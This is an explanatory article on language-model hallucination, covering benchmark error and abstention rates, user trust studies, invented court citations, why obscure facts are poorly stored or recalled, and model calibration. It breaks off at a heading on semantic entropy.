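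A smaller Anthropic model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, which is less than a third of GPT-5's, but its accuracy was only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly (26% of the 84% it did not get right). Haiku made far fewer errors than GPT-5 because it answered far fewer questions, but its answers were no more reliable. Leaving partial answers aside, about 58% of them were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

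The best-scoring model also varied by subject, which the overall scores don't show. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

### The results in December 2026

The leading models have improved greatly since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting first in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two lower settings produced nearly the same scores, with accuracies of 78% and 77%.

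Fable 5.2 has the best net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. Subtracting the net score from the percentage correct gives an error rate of about 12%. The model abstained or gave a partial answer on about another 9%, so it missed 21% in total. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model missed. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

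Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The more precise figure is 4.2%, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), an article on the news site Auton AI News, which says it is the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%, it missed at most 55% of the questions, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly (4.2% of 55%). Its accuracy can't be above about 66%, because its net score would then exceed 64, the lowest of the three Fable 5.2 results that Artificial Analysis lists at the top of its net score ranking. At 66% accuracy, Carbon's error rate would be about 1.4%.

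Gemini 4 Carbon was therefore wrong on between 1.4% and 2.3% of all questions, and it abstained or gave partial answers on between a third and slightly more than half. Voss writes that it "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which most readers would take to mean that 4.2% of its answers were wrong, or that it answered 4.2% of the questions wrongly. The true error rate is about half that or less. Voss also compares the 4.2% with rates of 3.3% to 7% for other models summarizing documents. Those rates come from a different task and aren't percentages of missed questions, so the comparison means little.

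The table gives the scores from both dates. The error rates and the share of answers that were wrong are calculated from the published figures, and so are the net scores, except those of Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2. "Answers" here means correct and incorrect answers, excluding partial ones.

| Model | Version of test | Accuracy | Error rate | Share of answers that were wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
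|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1.4–2.3% | 2–5% | 4% | 43–64 |

Whether Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.2 is ahead on the net score, in which one wrong answer cancels out one right answer. If the score deducted *k* points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 12*k*. Carbon would overtake it once *k* passed a threshold between about 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. Someone looking up drug doses might reasonably set *k* above that threshold, while someone looking for leads to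 check might set it below one. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for an error.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, the third-lowest on the list, probably because it declines to answer most questions. In the original test, larger models were clearly more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Suppose a model with a rate of 8% got 5% of the questions right. It would answer 8% of the other 95% wrongly, or 7.6% of all questions. Despite its low hallucination rate, about 60% of the answers it gave would be wrong.

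Conversely, a model that knows a great deal can have a high hallucination rate, because the questions that a very accurate model misses are unusual. They presumably include the hardest questions, those on which it has learned something false, and any whose reference answer is wrong. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong and Fable 5.2 gave the true answer each time, those questions would make up nearly a tenth of its misses, and the grader would count every one as a hallucination.

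The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy to separate the leading models. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise in the best accuracy from 39% to 79% probably understates the improvement.

The newer models seem to know more, rather than to have seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original 6,000 questions, and a model that had trained on those would do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models, however, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions. More recent training data also explains little of the newer models' improvement, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information that first appeared in 2025.

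The models have not all become better at abstaining. The lowest hallucination rate fell from 26% to 4%, but the most accurate model still gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. The test also excludes web search, which many chatbots now use and which can introduce errors. For instance, when the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked about false claims circulating online, several models gave it misinformation, even after it had published articles on those claims.

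### When an incomplete answer counts as wrong

Reported error rates also depend on what graders accept as correct. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, describes a test by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked 18 models each of 121 questions about money five times. The 17 models still in use had an average accuracy of 43%, from which Randall concludes that chatbots made mistakes 57% of the time.

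Saturn passed an answer only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. According to Randall, more than half of the failures were omissions. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of the failures, which would be between 3% and 4% of all answers. An answer that leaves out a tax deadline isn't a hallucination, though it may well be bad advice and could cost someone more than an invented detail would. The 57% failure rate is not comparable with any score from AA-Omniscience, where the questions have a single short answer.

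Randall also reports Saturn's observation that the wrong answers were as fluent and authoritative as the right ones, so customers could not spot errors from the wording. If that is typical, users need another way to detect them.

### Whether users notice

Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Users may have missed the errors and not cared about the style. Or they may have noticed some of the errors and marked the eloquent chatbot down for them, but liked its style enough to make up the difference. In either case, their ratings were a poor guide to which chatbot was right.

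Maggie Liao of the University of Georgia and S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State ran an online experiment on chatbots' conversational style, described in the university news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and received an answer in either a more or a less conversational style. To isolate the effect of style, the researchers made every answer false. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants who got the more conversational version found the information more credible, even when it was blatantly wrong.

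Liao and Sundar also varied the help people had in checking the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Some had to click a button that checked the answer before they could go on, others could choose whether to click one, and the rest had no help. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked. Some of them may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust can't all be attributed to the check, but this doesn't apply to participants who had to click. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results don't show whether people trusted false answers more than true ones, or whether the buttons would have made them doubt correct information.

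Another approach is to show users how confident the model is or where its information came from. Augenstein (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, studied both kinds of indicator through eight interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators changed participants' first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. This is reassuring for questions that people later check, but a user who asks about an obscure fact may never learn whether the answer was correct, and would be left with the first impression.

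Participants were also unsure what a chatbot's "confidence" meant, and interpreted it in different ways. They considered sources crucial, but worried about how reliable the sources were and how much work it would take to check them. They were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator accompanied them. People evidently believe chatbots more readily on some subjects than on others, but being skeptical about a whole subject doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

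### Invented cases in court filings

In experiments like these, someone else chooses the questions, and the participants lose nothing by being wrong. But some lawyers submit invented precedents to courts even though they risk fines and their reputations and could look the precedents up fairly easily.

The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about material fabricated by AI. It includes *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided on 22 June 2023. A lawyer had used ChatGPT, and the entry lists ten items of fabricated case law. The case was the first prominent American example, and for some time there were few others. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that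 year.

The total has roughly tripled since. The software vendor Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, after an update on 10 October 2026. Voss reports 1,598 American cases by June, but this is probably the worldwide total, because the database listed fewer American cases four months later. In one of the more expensive cases, according to Voss, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

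These numbers are good evidence that people with strong reasons to check a chatbot's answers sometimes don't. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with chatbots, or how many of those contained inventions that no one caught. The growth in cases also doesn't show that models are getting worse. If five times as many people used chatbots for legal research and the models invented citations half as often, there would still be two and a half times as many bad filings. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented citations, and Charlotin now offers an automated checker for them, so courts are probably catching a larger share than they did in 2023.

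## Why obscure facts are harder

An obscure fact is one that few texts in a model's training data state. A fact can be obscure even if its subject is well known. People often mention a famous bridge, for example, but seldom say when it opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on facts that included the names of bridges, museums, universities and other institutions and the years they opened or were founded. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models got the name right 73% of the time on average, but the year only 47%.

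Researchers also speak of "long-tail" knowledge, after the long, thin end of a graph that ranks facts by how often people mention them. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the term very broadly, to cover low-frequency, domain-specific, cultural and temporal knowledge. But a model can fail on a question for several reasons that have little to do with rarity.

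**The fact is too recent.** Thousands of articles name the winner of the 2026 World Cup, so the fact isn't obscure. GPT-5 can't have learned it, because its training data ends in September 2024, but a model trained on later text would have no difficulty.

**Nobody has published the fact.** No text records what a particular commuter ate for breakfast this morning. More training data wouldn't help, and the only correct response from memory is to abstain.

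**The fact appears mainly in another language.** Li has asked new models for years about Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university whose challenges have Chinese titles. In May 2024 GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave made-up names for its challenges. In February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones from a single year. A model trained mostly on English text could miss such titles even if Chinese writers mentioned them often, although this contest is probably fairly obscure in Chinese too.

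**An obscure subject may share its name with a better-known one.** In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a more famous novel with the same title. GPT-4 may have learned about both books and still produced the more familiar name. Li found a similar effect among computer scientists. After adjustment for citation counts, models recognized those with common East Asian names 23% of the time and those with unusual names 45% of the time.

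### The first experiments

To test whether rarity itself causes errors, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated how often facts appear in the training data of several models whose data is public. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognizes the names of people, places and things. They did the same for thousands of questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did.

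The counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33% of those documents contained enough information to answer the question, so ten matching documents may include just three or four that state the fact. But the pairing of names did matter. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning only one of the names didn't predict accuracy.

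Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so the researchers checked this in two ways. First, they found that people who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. Second, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages, then trained another after deleting all the matching documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents. It did only slightly worse on those with few, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly either. This is good evidence that frequency in the training text affects accuracy and isn't just correlated with it.

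Many developers don't release their training data, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views as a substitute for how often a subject appears in it. The paper's test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They cover 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film or where a person was born. On the 4,000 questions about the least-viewed subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and a version of the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better overall, but almost all of the improvement was on popular subjects.

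Even these low scores include some correct guesses. When a question asked which country something was in, accuracy was high and hardly depended on popularity, probably because names often hint at the country. An obscure film's title doesn't hint at its director in the same way, and popularity made a large difference to accuracy on questions about directors.

Mallen and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph from Wikipedia, chosen by a search program, to each question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, this allowed a model with 2.7 billion parameters to beat GPT-3 working from memory. Across all the PopQA questions, the added paragraph led GPT-3 to correct a wrong answer on 17% but to replace a right answer with a wrong one on 10%. The paragraph contained the correct answer in 88% of the cases where GPT-3 corrected itself, but in only 14% of those where it switched to a wrong answer.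 The best results came from searching only when the subject was unpopular enough that the model was likely to answer wrongly from memory.

Sun and colleagues built a larger test, with about 18,000 questions on films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked subjects by popularity and divided them into a "head", "torso" and "tail", each accounting for a third of the total popularity. The tail is by far the largest group, with more than 99.9% of the films and other titles in the movie database IMDb. The researchers told the models to reply "unsure" when they were not confident.

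| Model | Popularity of subject | Accuracy | Error rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Torso | 33% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19% | 16% | 46% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama 2 70B | Torso | 13% | 33% | 71% |
| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6% | 39% | 86% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, and the errors include partly incorrect answers. GPT-4 made fewer errors on obscure subjects than on popular ones because it said "unsure" much more often, but the answers it did give were less reliable. Llama 2 did worse by every measure as subjects became more obscure.

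### Results on newer models

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old, and newer models have learned far more. Calderon and colleagues tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it, comparing facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63% of the rare ones. Thinking raised these figures to about 96% and 83%. In this test, rare facts were harder mainly because the model often failed to recall facts it had stored.

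Li's test goes well beyond the fairly prominent facts in Wikipedia. Many of the hardest questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with that person. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven equal tiers according to which of six increasingly capable models could answer them. The seventh tier contains questions that even the most capable of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong.

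On the sixth tier, GPT-5 scored 44% and the later GPT-5.5 scored 67%. On the seventh, the best models scored only 22–28%, and some of their correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Li's tiers measure rarity only indirectly, through difficulty, but the two are related. The median citation count of the researchers in the questions falls from 6,859 in the third tier to 325 in the seventh.

Citations only partly predict which researchers a model knows. Together with another measure of academic impact, they explained only about 35% of the variation. Recognition rates were much higher, at least 86%, for researchers who were associated with a very popular software tool or had their own Wikipedia page. Li attributes this to tutorials, blog posts and course notes, which repeat these researchers' names far more often than academic papers do. That fits Kandpal and colleagues' results, since the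 number of texts that connect the name with the fact seems to be what matters.

### How models store facts

Training reinforces a fact each time a text states it, but other texts keep changing many of the same weights, so the model may retain little of a fact that few texts state.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how repetition affects what a model stores. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. Because the details were random, a model couldn't infer them from patterns and had to store them.

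This also let the researchers calculate how much information a model had stored. Recording one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so each takes about 16 bits. With 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields of study and 263 employers, the five details come to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, models of several designs and a wide range of sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter. When each fact came up only 100 times, the figure fell to about 1 bit. Any wording of the fact counts as an exposure. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a single pass through a large web collection might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times.

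The figures measure how much a model can store when researchers train it on as many facts as it can hold. They don't mean that a model needs 100 or 1,000 exposures to learn a given fact. BLOOM's 25% accuracy on questions with around ten matching documents suggests that large models sometimes learn from far fewer.

Lack of space doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. If that ratio held at a trillion parameters, a model would have room for the five details about more than 40 billion people, several times the world's population.

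Real training data is much less favorable, because most of it contains little worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by making seven-eighths of the training text junk. The amount a model stored fell by a factor of 20 for useful facts with 100 exposures, but by a factor of only 1.3 for those with 1,000, so junk most affects the storage of rarer facts. With this much junk and 100 exposures per fact, our trillion-parameter model would have room for the details of only about a billion people.

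The researchers reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 by putting a special marker before every useful passage. A web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a document could work the same way, because a model can learn that the text after it tends to be worth storing. A model might therefore be more likely to store an obscure fact from a reliable, clearly identified site than one from an anonymous page.

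### Why a stored fact may not come back

The best-known example of failed recall is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues demonstrated with invented celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They gave GPT-3 extra training on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order.

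For facts that gave the description first, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 97% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that gave the name first, it could supply the description from the name 50% of the time and the name from the description 0% of the time. Given the description from one of these name-first facts, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same set.

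Next-token prediction explains much of this. When a model processes a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is the director of", training rewards it for predicting the film's title from the name. It never has to predict the name from the title, because the name comes first. GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the problem lies in what the weights retain from training, not in a general inability to reverse statements.

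*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that Llama scored 0% on a reversal test, while GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks in a text, scored about 80%. The reversal curse therefore comes at least partly from training models to predict text from left to right.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and obtained 1,573 correct pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the same pairs, even with ten attempts. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't identify him as her son when given her name. This test is less conclusive than the one with invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

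The order of words matters less for well-known facts, because people state them in many different orders, while obscure facts may appear in only one. In almost any large body of text, a few subjects get most of the mentions and a great many get hardly any. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that this is why even models trained on trillions of tokens still struggle with reversed questions. They trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact, and these models did far better on such questions.

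The leading models still have a milder version of the problem. GPT-5 scored lower on reversed questions about Wikipedia facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. They conclude that the models had learned the connection in both directions but failed to recall it in one.

That conclusion may be too strong. If "Oasis" is among the choices for the band that first played at the Boardwalk, the model can start from Oasis and check whether the Boardwalk fits, which is the direction it learned. A model that had learned the fact in only one direction could therefore pass the multiple-choice test. Thinking may help in a similar way, since a model can name several bands and check each one. With thinking, the difference between GPT-5's scores in the two directions fell from 9 percentage points to 2.

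Thinking can't do much to help a model answer questions about facts it hasn't stored. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, and no more than 20% of those it apparently hadn't stored. Li found a smaller benefit, averaging 2.3 percentage points across 30 pairs of models, and none in the hardest tier. But Li counted abstentions as failures, and some models abstained more often when thinking.

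### Invented academic references

Academic references are hard for a model to recall because each one combines several facts that the model can't work out from one another. Even a major paper's volume and page numbers may appear in few places apart from other papers' reference lists, and less studied subjects have fewer of these lists.

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six literature reviews with at least 20 references each. The reviews covered three mental disorders that researchers have studied to different extents. For each disorder, one review was a general overview and the other covered digital treatments, such as online therapy. The researchers then searched for every reference in Google Scholar and other databases.

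GPT-4o produced 176 references, of which 35, or 20%, didn't exist. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, a very widely studied disorder, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three. The real references also contained more mistakes when the subject was less familiar. About 64% of those on depression were completely accurate, compared with 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder. (The paper's abstract gives 59% for the latter, but its table shows that only 10 of 34 were accurate.)

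The kinds of mistakes fit the idea that arbitrary details are the hardest to store. Among the real references, 15% had errors in the list of authors and 38% had a wrong DOI, the string of characters that identifies a publication online. A working DOI doesn't prove that a reference is real, because 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to invented references led to genuine articles on unrelated subjects.

Rarity in the training data may not be the whole explanation. The researchers note that there have been more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating disorder. Asking for at least 20 references on binge eating disorder may have pushed GPT-4o to invent some, and 46% of the references in that review were fake. However, in the review on body dysmorphic disorder, which has even fewer trials, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references, and 24% of them were fake.

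The study was also small, with one response to each of six prompts, so a single unusual response could have changed the results considerably. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with several generations of more capable models, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to them. The large difference between depression and the other two disorders is more informative, because it matches the results of the experiments with simpler questions.

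### Whether larger models will solve the problem

Kandpal and colleagues were pessimistic about making models larger. They extrapolated from the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who could read the relevant text. Their introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵, but even that is about 200 times Li's rough estimate of 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5.

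That forecast now looks too pessimistic. It assumed that developers would add parameters to BLOOM and change nothing else, but they have also changed the training data and methods. Gemini 3 Pro stored nearly all of the rare Wikipedia facts in Calderon and colleagues' test, and the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience's specialist questions roughly doubled in about a year. These tests use different questions from Kandpal and colleagues', so they don't directly refute the forecast, but they do show that newer models have learned many obscure facts that earlier models hadn't.

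Li provides the strongest evidence that size still affects accuracy on factual questions. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although they improved quickly on tests of reasoning. Li argues that a model can learn a general method of reasoning and apply it to many problems, but must store each arbitrary fact separately. If so, better training methods alone won't enable a small model to store all the facts a large one can.

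Larger models have more space for facts, but they may also learn more from each exposure, and the correlation can't separate these effects. Li's scoring also makes a model that abstains look ignorant. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and scored more than 20 points lower overall than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which declined 15%. If newer open models abstain more than older ones, their scores could hide some improvement in what they know.

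The gain from size also depends on how obscure the facts are. A tenfold increase in size added about 30 percentage points to accuracy in the fourth tier, but only 2 in the seventh. Li finds that accuracy in each tier follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off. The open models may be too small to have reached the steep part of the curve for the hardest questions, so the small gain in the seventh tier doesn't show that its questions are almost impossible for larger models.

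The opposing argument is that there will always be more obscure facts beyond those a model knows. In its strict form, this is hard to dispute. People keep producing new facts, many of which appear in one document or none, and Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that a model with finite memory must make errors on some rare, arbitrary facts. A test like Li's will also always have a hardest tier, because the questions in that tier are selected for having been answered wrongly by a leading model. If a future model answered them all correctly, a researcher could find harder ones.

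But this doesn't show how often users will encounter the problem. A model could correctly answer nearly everything people ask it even if it lacked nearly all the facts in the world. So far, questions about many formerly obscure facts have become easy as models have grown larger and better trained, and there is no clear sign that this trend has stopped. The remaining failures will probably mostly affect people with specialist or local questions, such as a geneticist asking about a new software tool.

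For those users, what a model does when it lacks a fact matters as much as how many facts it has. Li looked at the questions in the three hardest tiers that models failed to answer correctly. GPT-4.1, one of the more knowledgeable models in the test, and its smaller version gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98–99% of the time. The small "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5 did so 3–4% of the time.

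## Whether a model can tell what it does not know

A chatbot could say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact. Obscurity explains why the model lacks the right answer, but not why it gives a false one instead of saying so. Either the model has no usable information about the gap, or it has some and its reply doesn't reflect it. Researchers have found a good deal of such information in models, but it is patchy, and much of it seems to be about subjects rather than individual facts.

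### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often their forecasts come true. The table gives invented results for two weather forecasters who each made 300 forecasts.

| Stated chance of rain | Number of forecasts | Days it rained, forecaster A | Days it rained, forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 65 |

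Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, while B is overconfident by 5, 15 and 25 percentage points, an average of 15. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error and usually write it as a fraction (0.15). They calculate it the same way for language models, using answers instead of days.

A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, someone who says "70%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A separate measure, AUROC, shows how well confidence scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

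In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They labeled each option with a letter and took the probability of that letter as the model's confidence. This avoided splitting the probability of a single answer between different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved both with size and with examples in the prompt. However, it got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above". This is discouraging for abstention, which also requires a model to reject every specific answer.

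For open-ended questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then measured the probability it assigned to that answer being true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, but less so without them. Models also tended to rate their own answers as too plausible. Showing a model several of its other answers to the same question made it better at judging the proposed one.

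Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. A model trained on trivia could partly predict which mathematics and coding questions it would get right, but its probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The predicted chance of success rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant document.

Such a predictor might learn only which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The effect was small, but it suggests that the models had learned something about their own knowledge.

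Early results also suggested that calibration would improve as models did. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

### What post-training does to confidence

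The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration also comes from GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and whose post-trained model was less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites this work for the general claim that post-training worsens calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with making the model more factual, so a model can answer correctly more often while its probabilities become less reliable for judging which answers are correct.

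The damage that post-training does to calibration may be partly superficial. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences looked miscalibrated, but that changing the temperature made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. Changing the temperature adds no knowledge, so post-training had presumably distorted the models' probabilities without erasing the information in them.

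Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what chatbots do, because users rarely supply a list of possible answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured calibration on open-ended questions, including trivia and the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used another model to group answers with the same meaning. The share of answers in the largest group served as the model's confidence. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", the confidence was 70%. A calibrated model would be right on 70% of the questions with that score.

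The researchers ran more than 650 such evaluations on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration through the pretraining loss. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each question of a certain kind, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the favored answer on all those questions would reduce the loss. Pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one. They proved parts of this argument and supported the rest with experiments.

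The explanation relies on the loss used in next-token prediction, so it covers supervised fine-tuning but not preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Results from three versions of Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, are consistent with this. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version with both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which was significantly miscalibrated.

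Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, because a model can't predict its final answer before doing the work. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up a fairly small share of the samples.

A well-calibrated base model can still invent facts often. If its most common answer to an obscure question appears in 10% of its samples, and answers that appear this often are right 10% of the time, the model is perfectly calibrated. But each sample states one answer, usually a wrong one. The variation between samples reflects the model's uncertainty, and a user who asks once sees only one sample.

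A chatbot could instead state its confidence in words, but that confidence may not match its accuracy. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested stated confidence on tasks such as rating the emotion in a text. GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of 0.33 on one dataset and 0.62 on another, and GPT-5-nano had errors of 0.27 and 0.45. Adjusting the confidence figures with labeled examples reduced all four errors to about 0.03 or less. But an adjustment can do this by moving every figure close to the model's average accuracy, which does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper also tested small models on labeling tasks, so the results may not apply to larger models or to factual questions.

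Stated confidence has been more useful in microbiology. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate their own knowledge of bacterial species and to answer questions about the species' traits, such as whether they form spores. Higher self-ratings went with more accurate answers, but the ratings were not comparable between models. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge "extensive" for 1,391 of 3,884 real species, while the larger GPT-4 gave that rating to only 111.

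The chat format may contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had tested chat models only in that format, so nobody knew how much of the miscalibration came from it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. The evidence for the answer is identical, so at least some of this confidence is unrelated to the fact in question.

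### Semantic entropy

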